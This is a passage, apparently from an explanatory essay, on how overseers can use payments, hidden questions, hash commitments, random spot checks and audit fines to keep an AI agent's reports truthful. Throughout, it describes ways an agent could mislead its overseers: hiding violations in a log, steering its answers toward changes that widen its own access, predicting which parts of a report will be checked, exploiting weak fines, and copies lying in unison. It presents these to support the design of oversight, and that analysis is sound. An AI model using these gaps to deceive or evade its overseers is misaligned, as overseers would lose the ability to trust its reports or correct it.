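The guarantee depends on the reporter being risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payoff. In the threshold example, if Alice disliked risk and knew the threshold, she would report 3 instead of 5, because she would then pay 3 for certain. If she enjoyed risk, she would report 100. In either case, she would gain nothing by lying if the price were exact.

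A cap on penalties can also encourage exaggeration, even if the reporter is risk-neutral. Suppose Alice can never lose more than 5. If she reports 100, she loses 5 with probability 3/100, or 0.15 on average, so she should exaggerate as much as she can. An overseer who clips extreme rewards to a fixed range could create this incentive by accident.

The draw of z also has to be fair. In Dobzinski and Ron's constructions, Bob has no reason to rig it, because he is indifferent between the outcomes and does not receive Alice's payments. If he did receive them, he would want a low z, because that makes her rebate smaller. A person or device that neither of them controls would then have to draw z.

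Randomising the payments does not help if no payments can make a rule truthful. The theorem also does not cover cases like the used-car sale, in which one party's payoff depends on what another knows.

### If the reporter can see the coins

Universal truthfulness removes the need for risk neutrality and for secrecy about the draw, but it removes most of the reduction in bits too. A universally truthful protocol uses its coin tosses only to choose among deterministic truthful protocols. If the outcome must always be the one that f prescribes, each of those protocols needs at least cc_IC(f) bits in its worst case, so the coin tosses don't reduce the worst-case number of bits.

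Randomising the reward can help if the protocol is allowed to settle for a worse outcome sometimes. Most research on this concerns auctions of m different items, and asks what share of the highest possible total value a short protocol can guarantee. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the difficulty there is usually finding a rule that payments can make truthful, because short protocols for honest bidders often use rules that no payments could make truthful. Computing the payments for the new rule may be easy.

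*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound that covers universally truthful protocols. The bound applies to two bidders with "XOS" valuations, in which a bundle's value is the highest of several appraisals, each of which adds up values for the individual items. If the bidders are assumed to be honest, a protocol can secure 3/4 of the best total value with polynomially many bits. A universally truthful protocol that secures more than 179/240 of it (about 0.746) with probability slightly above one half needs exponentially many. The gap is narrow, but it was the first shown between truthful auctions and auctions that assume honest bidders when communication is polynomial.

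Assadi and colleagues' proof uses a result from Dobzinski's *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2018). For sufficiently rich classes of valuations, a short truthful protocol can generate only a limited number of price menus, so each bidder can use one short message to identify the menu that their information creates for the other. Two bidders can therefore replace a short truthful conversation with a single simultaneous message from each. Assadi and colleagues then construct valuations for which single messages are not enough. Each bidder has an exponentially long list of valuable bundles and cannot tell which would fit well with the other bidder's until the two have exchanged information.

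With many bidders, universally truthful protocols do much better than the best deterministic truthful ones known. Qiu cites a randomised protocol for XOS bidders that comes within a factor on the order of (log log m)² of the best total value, where m is the number of items. The known deterministic truthful protocols come within √(m/log m). For 2^20 items, these factors are about 19 and 229, ignoring constants. It isn't clear how much of this difference is unavoidable, because lower bounds for deterministic protocols are weak. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proves its strongest bound beyond two bidders for three bidders, some of whom may want only one specific bundle. In that setting, deterministic truthful protocols with polynomially many bits cannot guarantee more than about 0.366 of the best value, while half can be guaranteed if bidders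 are honest.

Qiu's October 2026 paper gives the latest results for two bidders under the dominant-strategy version, in which truth must be best for every coin toss and whatever the other bidder does. The lower bound applies even to a fairly narrow class called weighted matroid rank valuations. Each item has a fixed weight, but the bidder can use only certain combinations of items, and values a bundle at the total weight of the best usable combination in it. The usable combinations must follow a regular pattern, but describing them all can still take exponentially many bits. A protocol that never pays these bidders and never leaves honest ones worse off for taking part needs exponentially many bits to guarantee 0.9999 of the best value. An ordinary ex post protocol can find the exact optimum for them with polynomially many.

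Qiu also has a positive result for two bidders who value an extra item less the more items they already have. The protocol gives away some of the items at random. For each remaining item, the bidder who states the higher value may buy it at the other's stated value. This protocol guarantees about 0.618 of the best total value with polynomially many bits. Before this result, nobody knew whether any truthful protocol using polynomially many bits could guarantee more than half.

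The choice between these standards depends on whether the AI system could predict the coin flips. An agent running on the same machine as its checker might be able to read the random number generator's seed. If the overseer flips the coins elsewhere, after the report is final, truthfulness in expectation is probably enough.

### One overseer or several

None of these theorems is about AI training, so applying them to an AI and its overseers is an inference. That inference suggests the exponential gap matters much less when there is only one overseer.

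A truthful price depends only on what the other parties know, so an overseer who holds all of that information can calculate the reward alone. Suppose the AI takes Alice's place in Dobzinski and Ron's first construction and the overseer takes Bob's. The construction needs 524,288 bits because the exact price has to appear in the messages. But a training reward goes to the software that updates the model, so the model doesn't have to read it. The AI and the overseer then need only the 42 bits that honest parties would use, although the overseer still has to compute and store an enormous number.

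If someone has to transmit the reward, a lottery can reduce the message to one bit. For a reward x between 0 and 1, the overseer gives a reward of 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The average reward is x, however many digits x has. With 32-bit payoffs, exact rewards for two parties could take 66 extra bits, while lotteries would take two.

A lottery with a single prize also makes risk neutrality less important. A reporter that cares only about the prize will want the highest chance of winning it, whatever its attitude to risk. This doesn't hold if the reporter also has a stake in the outcome, or if it cares about its total winnings over many rounds and values each further prize less.

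The drawback is that randomising makes the reward noisy. A lottery with an average near one half has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it takes roughly 250,000 lotteries to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.001. Small differences in average reward between a true report and a false one could therefore be hard to detect during training.

The gap matters more when several reviewers or systems hold the facts that determine the reward. Suppose a security team knows which of an agent's 2^20 actions touched restricted data, and a customer knows which actions it had not authorised. The payment that keeps the agent truthful includes a deduction for every action on both lists, much like the shared flags in Alice's price. Counting these actions exactly takes on the order of a million bits. Instead, the overseer can draw one action at random, send its 20-bit number to both parties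 and get one bit back from each, indicating whether the action is on their list. If it is on both, the overseer deducts 2^20 times the usual amount for a single action. The expected deduction is correct, but the rare penalties are huge, and capping them would bring back the incentive to lie.

Two computers can exchange a million bits, only 128 kilobytes, almost instantly. If both lists exist and can be shared, there is little reason to accept so much randomness. Sampling is more attractive if the owners can't share their records for legal or commercial reasons, or if the lists don't exist yet. For example, two reviewers who each need a minute per entry would together spend about 35,000 hours judging the whole log, but only two minutes judging one entry.

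Dobzinski and Ron's theorem does not ensure that such reviewers are honest. It assumes that a party's information affects only its own payoff, but two reviewers of the same log have information about the same facts. An AI reviewer with a stake in the agent's reward could lie about the entry the overseer draws.

Randomising the reward also fails to solve the plain log problem, where there is one agent and the overseer has not judged any entries. If the odds of each reward depend only on the reported count, every count has a fixed expected reward, so the agent can still report whichever count has the highest.

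## What does it cost to hide the question until the AI has answered?

Besides paying an AI, an overseer can influence its report by controlling what it knows when it answers. This doesn't help under the ex post standard, but under the Bayesian one, an AI that doesn't yet know the question may have no reason to lie. However, it then has to answer many questions whose answers the overseer will never use.

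Hiding the question is often unnecessary. In the example of the single object, which Alice values at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and Bob at anything from 0 to 5, ex post truthfulness required one extra bit. But if Alice knows only that Bob's value is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the 3-bit protocol is enough. She announces a value, and Bob takes the object if his own value is higher. Otherwise she gets it for half of what she announced, which is Bob's average value when he loses. If the object is worth 3 to her and she announces 3, she wins it with probability 3/5 and pays 1.50, for an average gain of 0.90. Announcing 2 or 4 would give her an average gain of only 0.80.

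Fadel and Segal prove that this works for every rule that some payments can make truthful ex post, as long as the parties' information is independent. Suitable payments make any honest protocol for such a rule Bayesian incentive compatible, with no extra bits and no secrecy. Van Zandt (2007), in *Communication Complexity and Mechanism Design*, asks when designers can treat incentives and communication as separate problems, and for these rules they can. Hiding the question requires extra bits only when no payment would keep a reporter who knew the question truthful.

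### The Expert and the Manager

Fadel and Segal's example of such a rule has two people, an Expert and a Manager. The Expert knows a one-to-one table that matches k actions to the k consequences they produce. She also privately values each action at some number between 0 and 1. The Manager wants one particular consequence but doesn't know which action produces it. The rule is to take that action. The table, the Expert's values and the Manager's wish are independent and uniformly random, and the Manager learns what the action did only after settling the payments.

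Suppose action A makes a product faster, B makes it cheaper and C makes it safer. The Expert values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. If the Manager says he wants "cheaper", the Expert will answer "A". He could attach a payment to each answer, but payments that make this Expert honest would make an Expert with other preferences lie.

If she has to fill in the whole table before he names his wish, the temptation disappears. Whichever one-to-one table she writes, each action has a one-in-three chance of being the one he takes, so she gets 0.5 on average. If she moves A to "cheaper", she has to take it away from "faster", and she doesn't know which of the two he wants.

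For 2^20 consequences, asking directly takes 40 bits: 20 for the wish and 20 for the action. The full table takes about 19.5 million bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to match a million actions with a million consequences. Fadel and Segal prove that no deterministic protocol can keep the Expert truthful with fewer than

½ · log₂ C(k, k/4)

bits, where C(k, k/4) is the number of ways to choose a quarter of k things. For large k this is about 0.41k, or roughly 425,000 bits in this case. The gap is exponential, as it can be for ex post truthfulness, but here the extra bits go into keeping the Expert in the dark instead of finding the right price.

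### Why partial secrecy is expensive

Fadel and Segal's proof shows why the Manager can't save bits by giving a hint, such as "my wish is among these thousand consequences", and having the Expert fill in only that part of the table.

If the Expert knows that the wish lies in some set S of consequences and still has something to say, she must already have revealed which actions, as a group, produce S, though not which action produces which consequence. Otherwise, she could still choose between two tables that put different groups of actions behind S, and so between two lotteries, one of which might include her favourite action. To keep her honest, the difference in payment would have to match exactly the difference in the lotteries' average value to her. That difference depends on her preferences, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite conversation can determine them exactly.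 Once she has revealed the group, she gains nothing by lying, because the Manager will take a random member of it whatever she says next.

There are k possible wishes at first, and the Manager's hints narrow them down. Before each hint, the Expert doesn't know which smaller set he will point to, so she must already have revealed the groups behind every set he might name. Fadel and Segal follow the conversation to the point where every possible next hint would leave fewer than half of the consequences, which it reaches with probability at least one half. Some combination of the sets he might name next then contains between a quarter and a half of all consequences, and she has to reveal the actions behind that combination.

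Doing so singles out one of at least C(k, k/4) equally likely groups, which requires at least log₂ C(k, k/4) bits. This happens at least half the time, so the average is at least half that many bits.

The bound therefore applies to the average conversation as well as the longest one, and it matters even if the Manager rarely needs an answer. Fadel and Segal also consider a case in which he usually has no question. If he has one once in 400 times and there are 2^20 consequences, an honest Expert and Manager need about 1.1 bits on average, while any truthful protocol needs more than 1,000.

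The proof also points to a truthful protocol that is much shorter than the full table. The Expert first lists, in no particular order, the k/2 actions that produce the first half of the consequences. The Manager says which half contains his wish. The Expert then splits the actions that produce that half in the same way, and they continue until one action is left. At every stage she has already revealed the group from which the action will come, so she can't gain by lying. The first split takes at most k bits, the next at most k/2, and so on, so the total is less than 2k bits.

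| Bits needed | 1,024 consequences | 1,048,576 consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question, honest Expert | 20 | 40 |
| Lower bound if the Expert is self-interested | 413 | about 425,000 |
| Repeated halving | about 2,030 | about 2.1 million |
| Full table, then the Manager's choice | about 8,800 | about 19.5 million |

### Fixing the table without sending it

The lower bound holds even against an Expert with unlimited computing power. If her computing power has realistic limits, she can commit to the table instead of sending it. A commitment is a short message that fixes a long report before the reporter learns which part the overseer will read.

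The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Some inputs must share the same output, but nobody knows how to find two that do. With a table of four entries, the Expert hashes each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. She then hashes h₁ with h₂, h₃ with h₄, and the two results with each other. The last hash is the root of the tree, and she sends the Manager only that. If he later asks for entry 3, she sends the entry, h₄, and the hash of h₁ and h₂. He can recompute the root from these and check it against the one she sent. To pass off a different entry, she would need two inputs with the same hash.

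Doubling the table adds one hash to this proof. For 2^20 entries, the Expert sends a 256-bit root and later 20 hashes (5,120 bits) for each entry she opens. Web security is starting to use proofs of this kind. In the IETF's draft internet standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an authority that issues website certificates logs them all in such a tree, and each certificate carries the proof for its own entry.

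Opening one entry isn't enough to keep the Expert honest, though. A hash tree fixes the table but doesn't show that it is one-to-one, so she could commit to her favourite action in every entry and get it whatever the Manager asked.

Fadel and Segal don't discuss commitments, but a short calculation shows how to repair this one. After the Manager names his wish, he also draws one of the other entries at random, and the Expert opens both. If they show the same action, she pays a fine F. Let G be the difference in value between her favourite and least favourite actions. If her table leaves out d actions and repeats others in their place, she gains at most dG/k on average. At least 2d of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of entries then match, so the fine deters her if

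F · 2d / (k(k − 1)) ≥ dG / k, or F ≥ (k − 1)G / 2.

The whole exchange takes 10,576 bits for 2^20 consequences, but the fine has to be about 524,000 times the most the Expert could gain. An Expert who writes her favourite action everywhere always gets caught, but the two openings expose one who changes a single entry only about once in 550 billion times, which is why the fine has to be so large. Few overseers could impose such a fine, and a cap on penalties would make small lies profitable again. Opening 32 entries and fining every matching pair lowers the fine to about 1,060 times her largest gain, but lengthens the exchange to about 165,000 bits.

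A second tree solves the problem with fewer bits, 10,792. The Expert also commits to the reverse table, which lists the consequence of each action. When the Manager names his wish, she opens the matching action in the first table and then that action's entry in the second, which should show his wish. The reverse table holds only one consequence per action, so the wishes that pass this check all lead to different actions. She can gain at most G from a false table on each wish that fails, and a fine of G cancels that gain.

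The only random element in the two-tree version is the Manager's wish. This version uses about a fortieth of the bits that Fadel and Segal's theorem requires because it assumes the Expert has limited computing power. The theorem doesn't assume this, and an Expert with unlimited computing power could find many tables with the same root and open whichever suited her. For small tables, the hashes add more bits than they save. With 1,024 consequences, two trees take more than 5,600 bits, while repeated halving takes about 2,030 and needs no assumption about computing power.

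### Do coin tosses lower the bound?

Fadel and Segal's protocols are deterministic. Randomised payments removed most of the extra communication needed for ex post truthfulness, so coin tosses might also shorten the Expert's report.

Rubinstein and Zhao (2021), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions*, give an example in which hiding a random draw requires very little communication on average. Suppose the best auction gives a buyer the object with a probability p that depends on his private value. Stating p exactly could take infinitely many bits. Instead, the seller draws a random number τ between 0 and 1, and the buyer sends the binary digits of p one at a time. They stop at the first digit that differs from the corresponding digit of τ, and the buyer gets the object if p is larger. Each digit ends the exchange with probability one half, so he sends two on average.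 Along the way he learns only that his digits have matched so far, which gives him no reason to change the rest. The saving applies only to the average. According to *Quantum Communication Complexity of Classical Auctions* (2023), the worst case still depends on the number of options the auction offers.

In another of Rubinstein and Zhao's examples, keeping a buyer truthful takes extra communication even with coin tosses. A seller has n items, and the buyer wants any one item from a private list. The seller knows what a buyer with each possible list would pay. An honest buyer could pick an item from his list at random and name it along with his price, which takes on the order of log n bits. A self-interested buyer would name a low price. To keep him truthful, the seller has him send the whole list, draws an item from it at random and charges the price that goes with that list. The possible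 lists overlap so little that a buyer who sends a cheaper one will probably get an item he doesn't want.

Like the Expert, the buyer has to describe everything before he learns which part matters. Rubinstein and Zhao prove that this is close to unavoidable. Even with trusted coin tosses and only approximate truthfulness, a protocol needs on the order of n bits on average to secure any fixed share of the best revenue. Their result also answers a question that Fadel and Segal left open. The proof about the Expert relies on preferences with unlimited precision, which no AI system has, so the gap might have existed only because of that assumption. The buyer's values need only a few bits each, and the gap is still exponential.

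Whether the bound for the Expert still holds if the parties can toss private coins appears to be an open question. Rubinstein and Zhao point out that a seller's coin tosses can count as part of her private information in Fadel and Segal's model, and the Manager's could too. But the proof assumes that the remaining wishes are equally likely, and hints that depend on coin tosses would make some more likely than others. The argument may well extend to this case.

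### What hiding the question cannot do

A hash tree is only as safe as its hash function, and here an AI system may have a motive to break that function. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's models found new mathematical attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) reports that by December prominent cybersecurity figures were worried such discoveries could undermine the encryption behind digital currencies.

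Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, is less concerned about ciphers like AES. The new attack covers only 7 of AES's 10 rounds, and the model found nothing stronger. Hash functions are built on similar principles, and the best published collision attacks on SHA-256 reach 38 of its 64 steps. The risk therefore looks small for now. An overseer who worries about it can have a trusted computer store the full table instead.

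A more serious weakness is that telling the truth is only weakly optimal for the Expert. Every one-to-one table gives her the same lottery over actions, so she does as well with a false one as with the real one. If working out the real table takes effort, she does better to make one up. Payments based only on her messages can't change this, so the Manager would have to check some entries against the facts.

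The question must also be unpredictable. Suppose the Expert in the three-action example thinks there is an 80% chance that the Manager wants "cheaper" and a 10% chance of each alternative. The true table gives her 0.5 on average, while swapping A and B gives her 0.85. Because the false table is still one-to-one, neither the search for duplicates nor the reverse table exposes it. A longer report wouldn't help, because the payment needed to offset her gain depends on preferences that only she knows.

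### Asking an AI for a full account first

The Expert could be an AI agent that has worked out what each possible change to a software system would do, and that prefers changes that widen its own access. If a manager asks which change will reduce loading times, the agent can name the one it prefers. If it must write down the effect of every change before it hears the question, it can list its favourite under one effect only by removing it from another.

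The number of bits sent is rarely the obstacle. The full table for 2^20 changes takes up about 2.4 megabytes. An ordinary program could store it, check it for duplicates and show the manager the one line they need, so the manager would read only 20 bits.

The bigger drawback may be the extra work for the agent. Fadel and Segal's Expert already knows her table, but an AI agent might have to analyse a million changes so that the manager can use one. A commitment doesn't reduce that work, because the agent needs every entry to compute the root. It helps mainly when the account is too large or too sensitive to hand over. If it is sensitive, the agent should add a random string to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can recover the unopened entries by trying every possibility.

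An AI may be better than a human expert at predicting which part of its account a manager will use. It can often infer from its instructions what the manager cares about, and a model trained on thousands of such exchanges could learn which parts overseers tend to use. Managers can still choose at random when several parts would serve them equally well, such as when deciding which of ten finished modules to release first.

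The Expert's table works because her favourite action can appear in it only once. The log of 2^20 actions has no such limit on its labels, so an agent can label every entry "allowed" to look good. Hiding which labels the overseer will read doesn't reduce the incentive to do this, and a hash tree would only stop the agent from changing the false labels later. Even if the overseer knew that exactly 340 entries were violations and required 340 "violation" labels, the agent would have no reason to put them on the right entries unless someone was going to judge some of those entries.

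## How far can random spot checks replace reading the whole report?

An overseer who judges even one entry knows something that could contradict the agent. Fadel and Segal give a small example of how this helps. An agent knows a string of m bits, and the decision depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In the log, the question would be whether the agent broke the rule an odd number of times. The agent's payoff is 0 if the answer is "even" and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, if it is "odd", and only the agent knows which. The overseer knows one bit, at a random position that the agent can't predict.

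An honest agent needs only one bit to report "odd" or "even". But an agent that dislikes the answer "odd" would always send "even", and the overseer's bit can't contradict it, because a single bit of the string is compatible with either answer. If the agent has to send the whole string, a false answer requires at least one false bit. The overseer compares their own bit with the matching bit in the agent's string, and a large enough fine for a mismatch makes honesty the best choice on average.

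For the log, this raises the number of bits sent from 1 to 1,048,576. Fadel and Segal also argue that any truthful protocol needs at least log₂ m bits, or 20 for the log. A protocol of depth d has fewer than 2^d forks, so the agent has fewer than 2^(2^d) possible plans. If d is less than log₂ m, there are fewer plans than strings, so two strings must share a plan. Suppose both are even. Changing one bit of the first string to match the second, at a position where they differ, gives an odd string in which each bit matches one of the two even strings. An agent that holds this odd string can follow the shared plan, and no bit the overseer might know would prove that it lied.

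This argument only considers fines for proven lies. Payments can also make a lie unprofitable on average when no single bit proves it false, so the exact figure of log₂ m is less certain than the conclusion that one bit from the agent is not enough. Fadel and Segal see the example as one reason to doubt Crémer and McLean's well-known auction design, in which the seller uses correlations between bidders' information to take all of their profit, because it may need far too much communication.

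### How large the fine must be

Let G be what the agent gains from a lie, p the chance that a check exposes it, and F the fine. Truth is the best choice if

p · F ≥ G.

The incentive margin, pF − G, is the amount the agent expects to lose by lying. In the parity example, the agent gains 1 by lying and needs to falsify only one bit, which the overseer finds with probability 1/m, so the fine must be at least m.

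If the agent also forfeits its gain when the overseer exposes the lie, the condition becomes p(F + G) ≥ G. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) applies this to agencies that give a scarce resource to the k applicants with the highest scores. The resource is worth 1 to each applicant, the agency can carry out B audits, and an applicant caught lying loses the resource and pays a fine c. Everyone is truthful if (1 + c)·B/k ≥ 1. With 100 recipients and 10 audits, the fine has to be at least nine times the value of the resource.

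*Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* reaches a similar result for offenders who might claim to be poor to pay less. The best fine for misstating wealth is the fine for the offence divided by the probability of an audit. If the offence carries a fine of $1,000 and the authority audits one offender in 20, the fine for lying should be $20,000.

### One path through a million entries

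To apply this to the log, the agent labels each entry 1 if it broke the rule and 0 if it didn't. It adds the labels in pairs, then adds those subtotals in pairs, and so on until only the total is left. The labels and sums form a binary tree of about 4.2 million bits, which the agent fixes with a hash commitment before the overseer makes any random draws.

The overseer starts with the total, which takes 21 bits. They read the two subtotals below it and check that these add up to the total and that neither is negative or larger than the number of entries it covers. They then toss a coin to choose one of the two and repeat the process below it. After 20 tosses they reach a single label and judge that entry. The pairs of subtotals take 40, 38, 36 and so on down to 2 bits, or 420 bits altogether. The overseer therefore reads 441 bits, apart from the hashes, which a program can check. If they read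 only the left subtotal of each pair and subtracted to get the other, they would read 231 bits.

If the reported total for m entries is wrong by h, the overseer will discover an error with probability at least h/m. The proof is by induction on the size of the tree. With one entry, the label is 0 or 1, so it can only be wrong by 1, and judging the entry always reveals this. Now suppose the claim holds for m/2 entries, and take a tree of m entries with a total that is wrong by h. If the two subtotals don't add up to the total, or if one is outside its range, the overseer notices immediately. Otherwise, let a and b be the sizes of the errors in the two subtotals. Together they must account for the error in the total, so a + b is at least h. The overseer enters each half with probability one half, so the chance of finding an error is at least

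½ · a/(m/2) + ½ · b/(m/2) = (a + b)/m ≥ h/m.

The range check is essential because, without it, an agent with 340 violations could label one violation-free entry −340, report a total of 0 and make every sum correct. The overseer would discover this only if the path happened to end at that entry.

An agent that mislabels h entries and adds everything up correctly is caught with probability exactly h/m, so the bound can't be improved for this check. If it hides all 340 violations, it is caught about once in 3,084 checks. If each hidden violation is worth g to the agent, the fine F has to satisfy F·h/m ≥ g·h, which means F ≥ m·g for any h. The fine for a single failed path must therefore be at least 1,048,576 times the gain from one hidden violation.

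Following t random paths, and fining the agent separately for each one that fails, reduces the fine per path to m·g/t. With 100 paths, the fine is about 10,500 times the gain, and the expert spends an hour and forty minutes. A single fine for any number of failures might not deter a very large lie, because the gain keeps growing with the number of hidden violations while the chance of discovery can't go above 1.

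Large fines also magnify the effect of mistakes. If an honest agent misreads the rule and wrongly clears 40 entries, it has a 1 in 26,214 chance of paying the full fine for one path. The overseer's errors are worse. If the expert misjudges 1% of entries, an agent that labels everything correctly pays about 10,500g on average, roughly 30 times what it could gain by hiding all 340 violations. Honesty is still its best choice, because a false label is far more likely to fail than a true one, but an agent free to refuse the job might do so.

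### How small a lie is worth catching

Real penalties are nowhere near a million times the gain. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, cite China's export control authority, which fines companies five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. Suppose that an overseer who finds one false label investigates until they know how much the agent hid, and then charges ten times the gain. A 10% chance of discovery is then enough. The number of entries they have to judge to get that chance depends on how many violations the agent hides:

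| Violations hidden | Entries to judge | Expert time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 104,858 | about 1,750 hours |
| 34 | about 3,240 | 54 hours |
| 340 | 325 | 5.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 11 | 11 minutes |

Less than a day of spot checks deters an agent from hiding 340 or more violations (0.03% of the log), but deterring it from hiding even one takes most of a year. Spot checks are therefore most useful when a roughly accurate count is enough, which depends on the rule. An overseer might tolerate 300 unreported formatting errors but not one unreported deletion of a customer's data.

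The tree doesn't affect these figures. If a trusted program can read all 1,048,576 labels and add them up, the overseer can judge a random entry without subtotals and have the same chance of finding a false label. The tree helps only when reading all the labels is a burden.

### Can a better encoding improve the odds?

A single false label is hard to find because it changes so little of the tree. Error-correcting codes spread such a small difference across a whole text. The polynomials from the equality problem can serve as such a code if the writer records their values at 2^22 points instead of one. Two logs that differ in one label then produce texts that differ in more than three-quarters of their positions.

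A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, uses the same idea to verify reasoning. The writer turns a proof into a longer, redundant text, so that a mistake anywhere in the original makes a large share of the possible checks fail. The PCP theorem, from 1992, covers any statement that has a reasonably short conventional proof. The checker uses coin tosses to choose which bits to read, and the number of bits stays fixed however long the proof is. If the statement is false, the checker rejects it with probability at least one half, whatever the text says. Ten independent checks reduce the chance of missing a false statement to less than one in a thousand.

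Checking a proof of the total would expose an agent that added up its labels incorrectly, but not one that changed a label. If the agent relabels one of 340 violations as permitted, it can write a correct proof that its labels add up to 339, even though the log contains 340 violations.

No other form of report would solve this problem. Suppose the overseer receives a report of 339 violations and then judges t entries, chosen by any random method. The report clears the other 1,048,237 entries. The overseer's chances of judging each of these add up to at most t, so at least one entry has a chance of t/1,048,237 or less of being judged. If the agent's only lie is about that entry, the overseer will almost certainly miss it unless t is very large. With one judgement, the subtotal tree is almost as good as any method can be. PCPs of proximity, a version of PCPs for inputs that the checker can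 only sample, guarantee detection only when the input is far from every input that would make the statement true. A log with one hidden violation differs from such an input in only one entry.

The odds improve only if someone encodes the facts themselves before the agent reports. A trusted recorder could store the agent's actions in an error-correcting code as they happen. If the rule were mechanical, such as a ban on writing files outside a certain folder, the agent could prove its count against the encoded log, and the checker would need to read only a few bits. But an ordinary program could usually apply a mechanical rule to every entry. If the rule requires an expert's judgement, the verdicts need encoding, so someone would have to judge the whole log first, as with fingerprints.

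### Why random audits are cheaper

Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s under the name "costly state verification". *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm whose earnings vary and an investor who can observe them only if someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the firm's payment can't depend on its earnings, because the firm would always report the earnings that led to the lowest payment. If a fixed rule determines when to audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a constant amount unless its earnings fall below a threshold, in which case it submits to an audit, much like a bankruptcy, and pays less.

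The audits therefore fall on firms that ask for leniency. The equivalent for the log is to check only the entries the agent clears, since it gains nothing by confessing falsely. This saves very few checks when the agent confesses to 340 entries out of a million, but it would save many if most entries were violations.

Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than his fixed rule. Suppose a firm earns either 40, of which it owes the investor 10, or 100, of which it owes 60. When it earns 100, it keeps 40 if it tells the truth, and 90 if it claims to have earned 40 and isn't audited. If the firm loses everything when an audit exposes the lie, and cares only about its average income, the investor needs to audit only five in nine reports of low earnings, chosen at random, whereas the fixed rule would audit them all. Lying then earns the firm 4/9 × 90 = 40 on average, the same as telling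 the truth.

The investor can audit less if punishments are harsher. In Townsend's model, if the firm's payoff can fall without limit, the investor can make the probability of an audit as close to zero as they like. It can't be exactly zero, because then the threat would disappear. No probability is therefore best, since the investor could improve on any positive one by reducing it and increasing the punishment.

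Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, look for efficient schemes when the authority can choose both payments and audit probabilities. In these schemes, people who report more wealth pay more and are audited less often, and those who are audited and found truthful get a rebate. Mookherjee and Png (1989) also found it best to audit some reports at random and reward honesty. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, count that paper among the foundations of the field. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, narrow the set of schemes that Border and Sobel's authority needs to consider and show that doing so does not reduce performance.

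Rebates work because deterrence depends on the difference in payoff between passing and failing an audit. If the largest possible fine is F, a rebate of R for passing increases that difference to F + R. A tax authority has to pay for the rebates, whereas a developer can add to a training reward for free. But if the total reward has a fixed range, giving every honest agent the same bonus doesn't help, because the bonus uses up part of that range.

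### When the only penalty is refusal

Some overseers cannot impose fines and can only withhold a benefit. Brzustowski and Erlanson's example is a regulator that gives out carbon permits. Every firm wants as many permits as possible, while the regulator wants to give each firm the number it needs, which only the firm knows. The regulator can audit a fixed number of firms, and the worst it can do to a firm that lies is give that firm no permits.

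In the best scheme, a firm can take a modest basic allowance and avoid an audit. A firm that asks for more may be randomly audited. It gets everything it needs if an audit confirms that it told the truth, but less than it asked for if it isn't audited, so an honest firm is better off being audited. Giving unaudited firms less than they ask for makes lying less attractive without requiring more audits.

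The scheme makes all lies equally profitable, because otherwise the regulator would spend too much effort deterring some of them. This determines the audit probabilities. If a firm would receive twice the basic allowance without an audit, it must face a 50% chance of one. A liar then gets twice the allowance half the time and nothing otherwise, which is no better on average than asking for the basic allowance. Firms that ask for more must face a higher chance of an audit. An overseer could use a similar scheme when several AI agents request computing time, giving each a small amount without an audit and granting larger requests in full only after one.

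Estornell and colleagues find that when an agency gives a resource to everyone above a certain score, its best policy is to audit uniformly at random among applicants who could have gained by lying. Without audits, the agency can keep applicants truthful only by ignoring everything they say about themselves. But working out who could have gained can be hard. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, and determining whether any policy can make everyone truthful is harder still, even with two applicants.

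### If everyone lies at once

In most of these models, honesty is a stable outcome, meaning that nobody gains by being the only liar. Das and colleagues ask what happens if the agents settle on whichever stable outcome is worst for the auditor. In their example, half the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. An agent that deserves 1 but claims 2 pays a penalty of 4 if it is audited. If the probability of an audit is p, the agent gets 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by telling the truth, so it lies if p is below one quarter and tells the truth if p is above.

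When the audit probability is exactly one quarter, the agent is indifferent between honesty and lying, and any mixture of the two is stable. The auditor's payoff can then be as low as 0.25, but a slightly higher audit probability raises it to nearly 1.875. An overseer who sets a fine at exactly the level the formula requires could therefore lose most of the benefit, so it is safer to set the fine somewhat higher.

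A fixed audit budget also means that the chance of an audit falls as more agents claim the higher payment. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and the auditor can carry out 250 audits. If everyone is honest, only 500 agents claim the higher payment, and the auditor can check half of them, twice as many as necessary. But if all 1,000 claim it, the chance of an audit falls to one quarter, and no agent gains by being honest on its own. Das and colleagues prove that with this budget or a smaller one, no audit policy can rule out everyone lying. With a larger budget, the auditor can announce a policy that responds to the number of high claims and makes universal lying unstable.

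This result may be more relevant to AI systems than to taxpayers. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and if training or a change of instructions makes one copy more likely to lie, it will probably affect the others the same way. Overseers would then need enough capacity to deter lying when every copy lies, even though most of it would go unused while the copies are honest.

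Das and colleagues also show that higher penalties never hurt the auditor in their model. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the number of audits without changing anyone's behaviour. But they assume audits never make mistakes, and an overseer who sometimes fines honest agents has a reason to keep penalties down.

### Can the overseer really impose such a fine?

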